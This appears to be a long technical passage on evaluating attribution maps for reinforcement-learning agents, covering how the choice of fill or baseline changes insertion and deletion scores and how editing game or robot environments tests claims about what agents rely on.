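Deep networks aren't linear, so an attribution isn't guaranteed the best score when the test uses the same fill that made it. Huber and colleagues measured how much this match matters for agents. In addition to their test with randomised layers, they computed insertion scores for 1,000 states of each of their four Atari games, restoring 84 pixels (about 1.2% of the frame) at each step. They left out deletion because it is too similar to how perturbation-based methods make their maps.

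They used two fills, black and uniform random pixels, and measured two outputs under each. The chosen action's Q-value, divided by its Q-value on the real frame, was meant to reflect the value of the state, and the advantage was meant to reflect the choice of action.

Before the main test, they tried 4,918 combinations of settings, such as patch size, filler and number of masks, on a set of ten states chosen to represent the full thousand. For each method, they kept the combination with the best overall insertion score among those that took at most three seconds per map. The overall score averaged the results for both fills, yet this procedure chose black as the filler for both occlusion and SARFA. They then also tested occlusion with grey and SARFA with blur. The results for Pac-Man were:

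| Map | Output measured | Black fill | Random fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA with black | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Black occlusion scored almost six times as much as a random map under a black fill, but less than a random map under a random fill. Grey occlusion scored below the random map under the black fill and above it under the random fill. The linear formula predicts this reversal because uniform random pixels are mid-grey on average.

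SARFA's results reversed in the same way. SARFA with blur did well only under the random fill. This surprised Huber and colleagues, since some methods use blur, which takes its colours from the frame itself, specifically to depend less on a colour. RISE came closest to working in all four tests, but scored considerably lower than occlusion and SARFA did with a matching filler.

The pattern was similar for Q-values in Frostbite, where black occlusion scored 5.65 under the black fill and 0.56 under random pixels, while grey occlusion scored 0.50 and 3.54. Breakout was an exception, as black and grey occlusion had similar Q-value scores under the random fill (−0.72 and −0.83), and versions of LIME, which scores predefined segments, did best in most of the tests.

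The standard deviations are large. In Pac-Man, the mean of 3.08 for black occlusion has a standard deviation of 3.2 across states, and the best Breakout result, 7.48 for a version of LIME, has one of 9.6. If the 1,000 states were independent, the standard error of the Pac-Man mean would be 0.1. But successive frames are similar, and if the states contained only as much information as 50 independent ones, the standard error would be 0.45. The Pac-Man reversal is still clear at that level. The result for the advantage in Space Invaders under the random fill is unclear, because grey occlusion scored 1.04, SARFA with blur 1.02 and a random map 0.89, all with standard deviations of at least 3.5.

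### What the reversals show

The Q-value and advantage results differ partly because the agents' two outputs contain different information. The reversal between fills concerns the maps and the test. Insertion under a black fill measures how well a map predicts the agent's output on frames partly covered in black, which black occlusion does well. The score does not show which objects the agent relies on during play. The reversal also does not prove that either map is wrong, since the agent may respond differently to black and grey. Huber and colleagues suggest that the dependence on the fill may be a flaw of current perturbation-based methods, and advise researchers to choose perturbations that are meaningful for their application.

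The metric also counts an overestimated Q-value as a success, and the size of the scores suggests that this affected the results. Each Q-value curve ends at 1 because the output is divided by its value on the real frame. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, a map that restored the normal Q-value immediately would score about 1. Averages of 3.08 and 5.65 would then mean either that the agents gave many partly restored frames several times the Q-value of the real frame, or that a few states with real Q-values near zero dominated the mean.

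*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) avoids this by measuring how far the model's output is from the original output. Its insertion curve falls towards zero as the output returns to its original value, so overshooting counts as an error. The study tests a forecasting model, but the same measure would work for a value function.

Rescaling each curve to run from 0 on the filled frame to 1 on the real frame doesn't solve the problem for agents. Huber and colleagues tried this with 28 versions of occlusion on Pac-Man. The standard deviation of the Q-value score was between 10 and 49, compared with 1.1 to 2.1 when they only divided by the real output. They think this happened because the agent sometimes valued the filled frame more than the real one, which turns the rescaled curve upside down.

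### Fills in other tests of agents

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* trains a network to produce attribution maps by showing the agent frames in which the background replaces the low-scored pixels. Its insertion and deletion tests use the same symbol for the missing pixels, so they apparently score the maps with the same fill used in training. The background is a sensible fill for a game, and the study adapts it to each environment, with an empty sea for Seaquest, blue for Ms. Pac-Man, black for VizDoom and grey for a driving simulator.

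On Super Mario Bros., the trained maps scored 67.6% on insertion, while the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues scored 20.2% and SARFA 21.4%. The trained method may well be better, but it was also trained on the fill used in the test, and we can't tell from these scores how much of its lead comes from that. Rescoring all the maps with a fill that none of the methods used would help.

The study varied the filler on Super Mario Bros. The background gave the best insertion score (67.5%, against 51.7% for black), but black gave a better deletion score (16.8%, against 20.4% for the background). The study uses the same symbol for the filler and for the fill in the tests, so changing one may also have changed the other. If so, each version was scored on a different test, and the scores don't show which filler gives the best map.

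For state variables, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compared seven methods on four games. Two of their metrics set variables to zero and check whether the agent still chooses the same action. Two others add a small amount of Gaussian noise and measure how far the output moves. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the ranking depends on which metrics one reads:

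| Method | Same action after zeroing the most important variables (lower is better) | Output change after adding noise to them (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.452 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.654 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.646 |

TabularSHAP, which computes Shapley values for a tree model trained to imitate the agent, ranks first of the seven methods in the first column and sixth in the second. TabularLIME ranks last in the first column but is close to the best in the second.

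The two metrics differ in both the perturbation and the output, so the fill alone may not explain the reversal. The perturbations do measure different things, however. In Cart Pole, an input of all zeros represents the ideal state, a motionless, centred cart with an upright pole. Small noise stays near the current state and measures roughly the local slope, which favours gradient-based methods. Xiong and colleagues also ranked the variables by both signed and absolute scores and kept the better result. Methods with negative scores are therefore judged on the better of two rankings, whereas SARFA, whose scores they treat as positive only, has just one.

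*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tests attributions on whole episodes rather than single outputs. It replaces the highest-ranked blocks of a robot policy's input, reruns the policy from the same initial state, and records whether the robot completes its task. The deletion score measures the loss of success, so higher is better. The paper's own ranking scored 0.810, compared with 0.670 for a ranking by the immediate change in the action. On insertion, the two rankings scored only 0.104 and 0.030, so the paper treats these scores as a relative comparison. Task success is a more meaningful output than a logit, but the results still depend on what replaces the blocks.

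Two attribution maps can score equally and still give different explanations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines a policy that plans vehicle routes. Perturbing the highest-ranked location changed the policy's decision in about half of the steps. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scored within 0.02 of each other on this measure but highlighted different families of features, so a practitioner could not use the metric to choose which explanation to report.

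### Eleven fills on image classifiers

Picard and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of fills, although they tested only classifiers. They used eleven fills to score about 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 network trained on ImageNet photographs. Some fills replaced the pixels with a single colour, such as black or the dataset average, and others with noise. The rest were made from the photograph itself, by shuffling its pixels, averaging its colours or scrambling its spatial frequencies.

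The ranking of attribution methods by deletion changed greatly with the fill, while the ranking by insertion was much more stable. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's features. Insertion's stability may not be a reason to prefer it, because about 80% of its score came from off-distribution images. About 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still close to the training data.

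They argue that insertion starts from an image the network has never seen, so it favours maps that make the image recognisable again in the fewest steps. This can produce the same ranking under many fills without showing what the network relies on for normal images. On a vision transformer, another type of image classifier, the insertion ranking was less stable.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score does not remove the problem either. Picard and colleagues found that the resulting ranking still depended on the fill. In a linear model, this happens because the same order scores best on both tests for a given fill, so it also scores best on their difference. The ImageNet comparison of integrated-gradients baselines described earlier used this kind of difference.

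An agent's insertion test also starts from a completely filled frame, so the same concern applies, but the 80% figure may not. A practitioner can measure how far the frame at each step is from the nearest recorded observation, as for the points on an integration path. Stopping a deletion test after the first few percent of pixels keeps the frames closer to real ones but makes the choice of fill more important.

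Picard and colleagues wanted a fill that removes information while keeping the image close to the training data, but none of the eleven fills did both well. They rejected inpainting because it can put back the cue being tested, such as the snow a classifier uses to recognise a husky.

They propose making a separate fill for each network by searching for an image that brings the activations of the last hidden layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for the dataset. This fill balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better than the others did. That doesn't show that it ranks attribution methods correctly, because the correct ranking is unknown.

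Nobody seems to have tested this fill on agents. If the last hidden layer is all zeros, the outputs equal the output layer's bias terms, which may favour one action or give a value far from the average during play. The practitioner would therefore need to check the outputs on the filled frame. The search may also produce a texture that never appears in the game.

### Comparing several baselines

Because no fill is neutral, a practitioner can't pick the best baseline by looking for the highest insertion score. It is safer to compute the attributions with several defensible baselines and see which findings they share:

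1. Before looking at any map, write down the claim and the output it concerns, and choose three to five baselines that suit it.
2. Compute the scores for the same observations with each baseline. Repeat each computation with several random seeds, which control the draws of baseline frames, noise or masks.
3. Add up the scores for each object or group of state variables.
4. For every pair of baselines, compare the ranking of the objects, the signs of their scores, and the objects at the top.
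5. Make the same comparisons between runs that use the same baseline but different seeds.
6. Report only the findings that hold for every baseline on the list.

Fixing the list of baselines first prevents the practitioner from dropping one because it gives an inconvenient result. The practitioner can still remove a baseline for a reason that doesn't depend on the attribution map, such as an extreme output at that baseline. All the baselines must also suit the same question. Attributions computed against frames from all of play explain something different from those computed against frames in which the agent waited, so a disagreement between them doesn't mean the explanation is unstable.

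The scores should be summed by object because most pixels in a game frame have scores near zero, and their order is mostly noise. A rank correlation over all pixels can therefore be low even when two maps mark the same enemy. Over $n$ objects without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of object $i$. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

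Suppose an agent dodges, and we explain the difference between its Q-values for dodging and for staying. The first two columns of scores come from expected gradients, which averages over many real frames, using a different seed for each column.

| Object | Real frames, seed 1 | Real frames, seed 2 | Black | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Bullet | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
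| Agent's ship | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score display | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wall | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The rank correlation between the two seeds is 0.9. It is also 0.9 between the first seed and the blurred copy, so switching to this baseline changes the ranking no more than a new random draw does. Between the first seed and black, it is only 0.3. Comparing the seeds therefore shows how much of a difference between rankings could be due to sampling. If the rankings from two seeds already differ greatly, the practitioner needs more samples before comparing baselines.

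With only five objects, a correlation of 0.9 is weak evidence by itself, because a random order has a 5 in 120 chance of scoring at least that high. Comparing over many states, preferably from different episodes, is more informative.

In this example, the enemy and the bullet both support dodging with every baseline, and the enemy is always among the top two objects. The blurred copy reverses their order, so the results don't support the claim that the enemy matters more than the bullet. The ship's score changes sign between baselines, so its direction should not be reported.

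The disagreement about the wall probably arises because expected gradients misses static objects and a blurred copy misses large uniform ones. These two baselines therefore can't show whether the wall matters, and the practitioner should test it separately rather than average the columns, which would hide the disagreement.

A small score can change sign by chance, for example when a score of 0.1 varies by 0.2 between seeds. It is therefore better to compare signs only for scores that are clearly larger than their variation.

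Methods without random draws need another way to estimate measurement noise. For occlusion, the practitioner can shift the grid of patches by two pixels and see how much the ranking changes. Retraining with a new seed does not show the measurement noise for one agent, because it produces a different agent that may have learned another strategy. Retraining is useful if the claim is about a training method.

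Practitioners can still use insertion if they test every map with every fill and include random maps. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* measures the gap between the attribution order and a random order for each case, then tests whether the average gap differs from zero. There, insertion had a larger average gap than deletion but weaker statistical evidence, because the gap varied more between cases. The same paired comparison would suit Atari states, whose scores also vary widely. A map fails if it beats random maps only under its own fill, which excludes both occlusion maps for Pac-Man Q-values.

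### When all the baselines share a fault

Agreement between baselines shows that a finding doesn't depend on the choice among them, but they can all be wrong together. Earlier, we saw a network that computed $6s_1 - 5s_2$ from two sensors that always agree. For a current reading of 2 on both sensors, integrated gradients gives the following scores:

| Baseline | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
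| (0, 0) | 12 | −10 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | −5 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | −2.5 |

All three baselines are realistic states, and they give the same ranking and signs. But a different network with the same behaviour could give the second sensor a score of zero, so their agreement doesn't establish that the sensor counted against the agent's action during play.

Agreement between baselines is also weaker evidence when the baselines are similar. Mid-grey, averaged uniform noise, and the average of black and white all give the same scores for a linear function, so their agreement there adds no evidence. Trying more fillers also won't reveal faults in the rest of the procedure. An enemy that the agent still remembers, or one of two redundant cues hidden alone, can score close to zero with every filler.

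## Testing the conclusion by changing the environment

Even when several baselines agree, every attribution score comes from inputs that the practitioner constructed. Checking whether an agent relies on a feature during play therefore requires a test that doesn't use the attribution's baseline. The most direct test is to change the feature in the environment and record what the agent does.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained Pong agents that scored well and had sensible-looking attribution maps. When they hid the opponent's paddle, an agent failed even to catch the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain that the agent estimates the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which works because the opponent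 always follows the ball. The maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so viewers wrongly assume the agent follows all the relevant objects.

A better filler would not have exposed this. The opponent's paddle did affect the output, so the map marked it correctly. But the score would be the same for an agent that watches the opponent to aim past it.

### From a map to a prediction

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers for claims based on saliency maps of agents and found 46, in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated a highlighted area as what the agent focuses on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, including the one about a tunnelling mode in Breakout, and none of the eight had such evidence.

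The three claims with further evidence show how little a test may need:

- In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers suspected that the agent had memorised its route. They added a pellet next to a path it had taken in training, and the agent didn't collect it.
- In Space Invaders, they suspected a fixed habit of shooting from the left. They inverted the formation of ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.
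- In Seaquest, they suspected that the agent ignored its oxygen level. Further runs showed that it died mostly from suffocation.

Other claims are hard to test. One is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could falsify this.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form: a set of concepts is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. In the Breakout tunnel example, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball there. The practitioner can then change the concept and check the behaviour. In Pong, if the opponent stands still, an agent that follows the ball should still return it, while an agent that relies on the opponent's position should miss.

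### Three classes of intervention

Atrey and colleagues sort changes to an image by what changes along with the pixels.

| Class | Game state changes | Concept of interest changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | No | Noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

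The perturbations used for most saliency maps distort the image without changing the game state, producing images the game could not have rendered. Changing the game state itself can be a "fat-hand" manipulation, a term from causal modelling for one that unintentionally changes more than its target. For example, moving the ball next to the paddle also shortens the time left to react.

Which changes preserve the concept depends on the claim. Moving a tunnel to the other side preserves it if the claim is that the agent aims at tunnels, but not if the claim is that the agent aims at the right-hand side. A test may also have to change the feature the claim is about, for example by hiding the opponent. This is legitimate as long as nothing else relevant changes with it.

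### Editing the state and measuring the effect

The original Atari games offer no simple way to edit a scene. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) therefore rewrites Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that a researcher can pause a game at any point, export its state, edit it and resume. The game then draws the frame with its usual code. *HackAtari* (Blüml and colleagues) instead overwrites the memory of the original games. It has more than 224 variations, including one in which the Pong opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

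With a simulator of either kind, a test can go as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the behaviour it predicts after the change, and a result that would count against it.
2. Choose states from many episodes in which the feature is present.
3. Copy each state, change only the feature, and let the environment render the frame.
4. Make another copy with a similar change to something that the claim treats as irrelevant.
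5. Run the agent from the original and both copies with the same random seed, and record its first action, its return and whether it succeeds.
6. Repeat with other positions or values of the feature.

Using the same seed ensures that the runs differ only because of the edit. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator built for such comparisons, which can rewind a run to any step and continue from an edited state.

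The edit may not last beyond one frame, so this is also worth checking. In the standard version of Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the enemies appear to follow a fixed list of positions. Tosch and colleagues warn that an enemy moved by hand jumps to its next position on the list.

The agent's first action in the changed environment is closest to what an attribution explains. Return and success show whether the agent's reliance on a feature matters over an episode, but they also change when the task gets easier or harder. For example, an agent that ignores an enemy will live longer if we delete that enemy. Hiding the enemy from the agent while it can still kill avoids this problem, because an agent that ignores it should perform as before. Small effects require many episodes to detect. With 100 episodes of each version, a fall in success rate from 0.95 to 0.90 has a standard error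 of about 0.04.

### The reflected tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox to test three claims about agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method. They made gradient, blur and object-removal maps of the edited frames. The first claim was that the agent aims at tunnels. It was based on a frame in which the map strongly highlighted a gap in the bricks.

If the claim is true, the tunnel should be highlighted in much the same way wherever it is. Mirroring the bricks from left to right removed the highlight on the tunnel, as did mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together. Sliding the bricks to the left weakened the highlight, and sliding them to the right strengthened it. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still differed from the original.

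In the fully mirrored frame, the ball, paddle and tunnel keep their positions relative to one another. The tunnel and its relation to the ball therefore can't explain the original highlight by themselves, and location on the screen must also matter.

However, an agent may use tunnels without treating the left and right sides alike. Training does not force a network to be symmetric, and an agent that always digs on the right may rarely have met a tunnel on the left. The reflection counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it is compatible with the claim that the agent aims at tunnels on the right. Atrey and colleagues conclude only that the hypothesis does not hold for all possible tunnels.

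The test also compares saliency maps rather than the agent's shots. A map of the mirrored frame still depends on how the network responds to a blur or a missing object in that frame, so a change in the map doesn't show that the agent aims differently.

Tosch and colleagues measured the agent's behaviour directly. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of completion, and recorded how long the agent took to clear that brick. The median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. The agent cleared one central column very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left more slowly. It took about the same time to clear each of the remaining bricks. When they watched the games, they saw the agent hit the ball to predictable places regardless of how the bricks were arranged.

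They too expected symmetry from an agent that can build tunnels, so the objection applies to that part of their argument. The predictable shots are stronger evidence because they don't depend on symmetry. But this agent learned with PPO, so the result doesn't establish what the A2C agent does.

A better test takes a frame with the tunnel where the agent usually digs and compares it with the same frame after the tunnel is filled with bricks. If 60% of shots go to that spot in both cases, the agent aims there out of habit. If the share falls from 60% to 20% when the tunnel is filled, the agent uses the tunnel, whatever it does on the other side of the screen.

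### The score display in Amidar

The displayed score in Amidar was often as salient as the player's character. The second claim was that the agent uses the score to guide its path across the board, which makes its paths similar from game to game. This is plausible because the game is deterministic, so the agent could use the score to identify where it is on a memorised route.

Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of the game, averaging over 50 samples. All four changes affected the reward the agent collected, typically because it died earlier, but the saliency of the display stayed close to what it was in the unaltered game. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

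| Change to the displayed score | Object removal | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The text of the study describes the correlations for object removal as insignificant in all cases but one, but in its table only the fixed score has a p-value above 0.05. The main point still holds, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for only 7.5% of the variance. The p-values also overstate the significance of the correlations, since successive time steps are not independent.

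The experiment shows that the display matters to this agent, since nothing else changed. It doesn't confirm that the agent is following a memorised route, because a score that jumps about or counts down is also unfamiliar, which could be enough to disturb the agent. A better test would be to display the score from an earlier point in the route. If the agent uses the score to track its place in a memorised route, it should then make the moves that belong to that earlier point.

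### Enemy distance in Amidar

The third claim was that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them. It arose because enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues first measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved salient enemies closer or further away at each step. A negative correlation between distance and saliency means that closer enemies are more salient.

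| Enemy | Object removal, normal play | Object removal, enemy moved | Blur, normal play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.03, because its reported p-value is 0.35. The study concludes that saliency and distance are at best very weakly related. But with the blur, all five correlations in normal play are negative and have tiny p-values, so the impression from watching the videos had some basis. When the experimenters moved the enemies, only enemy 1 kept a clear negative correlation. For the others, the pattern in normal play may come from something that changes along with distance, such as the stage of the game.

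These figures concern the map and don't show whether the agent avoids enemies. Tosch and colleagues tested that by starting all the enemies close to the player and replacing their fixed paths with other kinds of movement, including random turns and pursuit. At first the agent did surprisingly well, because it used the jump button to get past them. When it couldn't jump, it died quickly under every kind of movement except the fixed paths it had trained on. They infer that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

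### Distractors in front of robot arms

Dai and colleagues ran a similar check on their reaching robots. They added a cube to the scene with the same red colour and width as the target sphere, and compared the agents' success with their occlusion maps.

| Agent | Saliency on the cube | Success without the cube | Success with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaco, standard visuals, camera only | Large | 0.995 | 0.274 |
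| Jaco, standard visuals, with joint readings | Minimal | 0.995 | 0.258 |
| Fetch, randomised visuals, camera only | None | 0.983 | 0.913 |
| Fetch, randomised visuals, with joint readings | Present | 0.997 | 0.963 |

Both Jaco agents lost more than 70 percentage points, although from the maps alone one would expect the cube to distract the first agent far more than the second. In the Fetch pair, the agent with saliency on the cube lost 3.4 points, less than the 7.0 lost by the agent without it.

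The Jaco result is the more reliable of the two. When Dai and colleagues moved the cube among nine positions, the best training runs had success rates of 0.18 and 0.20 for the Jaco agents, and 0.50 and 0.49 for the Fetch agents. The difference between the Fetch agents had disappeared. The maps also come from the best run of each set-up, while the success rates in the table are averages over all runs, so part of any mismatch could come from comparing different networks.

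The nine positions also show why one placement is not enough. The Fetch agents seemed almost unaffected by the cube in its original place, but when its position varied, the best of them failed half the time.

An attribution map and a success rate can support different conclusions and both be correct, because the map describes one frame while an episode lasts up to 20 steps. A small pull towards the cube at each step can add up to a miss by the end of the episode.

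### When the changed environment is unfamiliar

A scene can be rendered normally and still be unfamiliar to the agent. Dai and colleagues made the robot arms invisible to test whether the agents locate their own arm by sight. Success rates fell to between 0 and 0.023 in every set-up except the Jaco agent with randomised visuals and joint readings.

The unfamiliar scene could itself have caused the drop, as it could have when Shi and colleagues hid the whole robot. Among the Fetch agents, only the one trained with randomised visuals and joint readings had a map that did not mark the gripper, yet its success fell from 0.997 to 0.023. Either the map missed a real reliance on the gripper or the empty scene confused the agent, and the test does not show which.

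A more specific test would be to have the simulator draw the arm 5 cm to the left of its true position. An agent that locates its arm by sight should miss by about 5 cm in a predictable direction, whereas confusion alone should not bias its errors in that direction. Drawing the arm in another colour at its true position serves as the control, since this change is also unfamiliar to the agent.

The test on the opponent in Pong can be refined in the same way. Hiding the opponent leaves a court with one paddle, which the agent has never seen. Making the opponent stand still instead keeps every object in view and breaks only the link between its paddle and the ball. This combination is still new to the agent, which is unavoidable because any test that separates two features that always occur together in training creates a situation the agent has not seen.

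A drop in performance can also mean that the new task is harder. Blüml and colleagues guard against this by using changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. They had people practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and a changed version. People did better on 13 of the changed games and worse on 2. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents in the comparison, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

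The human results make it unlikely that difficulty explains the drop in the agents' performance. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, but the drop alone doesn't show which shortcut, and the unfamiliar picture could cause some of the drop. The Pong case is more convincing because the researchers identified the cue and broke its link to the ball.

### When nobody can edit the simulator

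Researchers can make some changes to a game by editing the frame. Atrey and colleagues point out that they could have moved the bricks in Breakout this way. When objects are on a plain background, the edited frame can match what the game would draw, and it supports a claim about the agent's action in that frame. Frame editing is less suitable for repeated changes when the agent has a recurrent memory, because the memory retains the effects of earlier edits.

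The practitioner can also search recorded play for pairs of states that are alike except for the feature, and compare the agent's actions. A consistent difference supports the claim that, among states the agent visits, its actions vary with the feature. It doesn't show that the feature causes the difference, because the pairs may also differ in something that nobody matched. Finding no difference gives the practitioner a reason to doubt the claim before running more demanding tests.

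Recordings can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. Déletang and colleagues demonstrated this with a T-shaped maze that has a reward at the end of one arm. Agent A trained in mazes where the floor, grass or sand, always indicated the correct side, while agent B trained with every combination of floor and reward position. In mazes with the usual pairing, both turned left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. When the experimenters set the reward's position independently of the floor, the probability stayed at 0.996 for agent B but fell to 0.536 for agent A, which had learned to follow the floor. Matching states in recordings with the usual pairing couldn't have revealed this, because those recordings contain no two states with the same floor and the reward on different sides.

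Retraining without the feature is possible if the practitioner can run the environment and filter what the agent receives. Delfosse and colleagues build agents that act on a list of named concepts, such as the distance between two objects, so a user can delete an entry. In Pong, deleting the distance to the opponent's paddle forces a new agent to use better cues, such as the ball's position. The new agent certainly isn't using the deleted feature, and if it plays well, the task doesn't require that feature. As with the retrained walking robots of Yu and colleagues, this doesn't show what the original agent used.

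If none of these options is available, the practitioner can still report the measurement itself, including the output, frames and replacements used. For example, others can check the claim that "covering the wall with a mean-frame patch lowered the log-odds of turning by 0.8 on average over 200 frames." The explanation that the agent steers by the wall remains a hypothesis until someone tests it by moving the wall.
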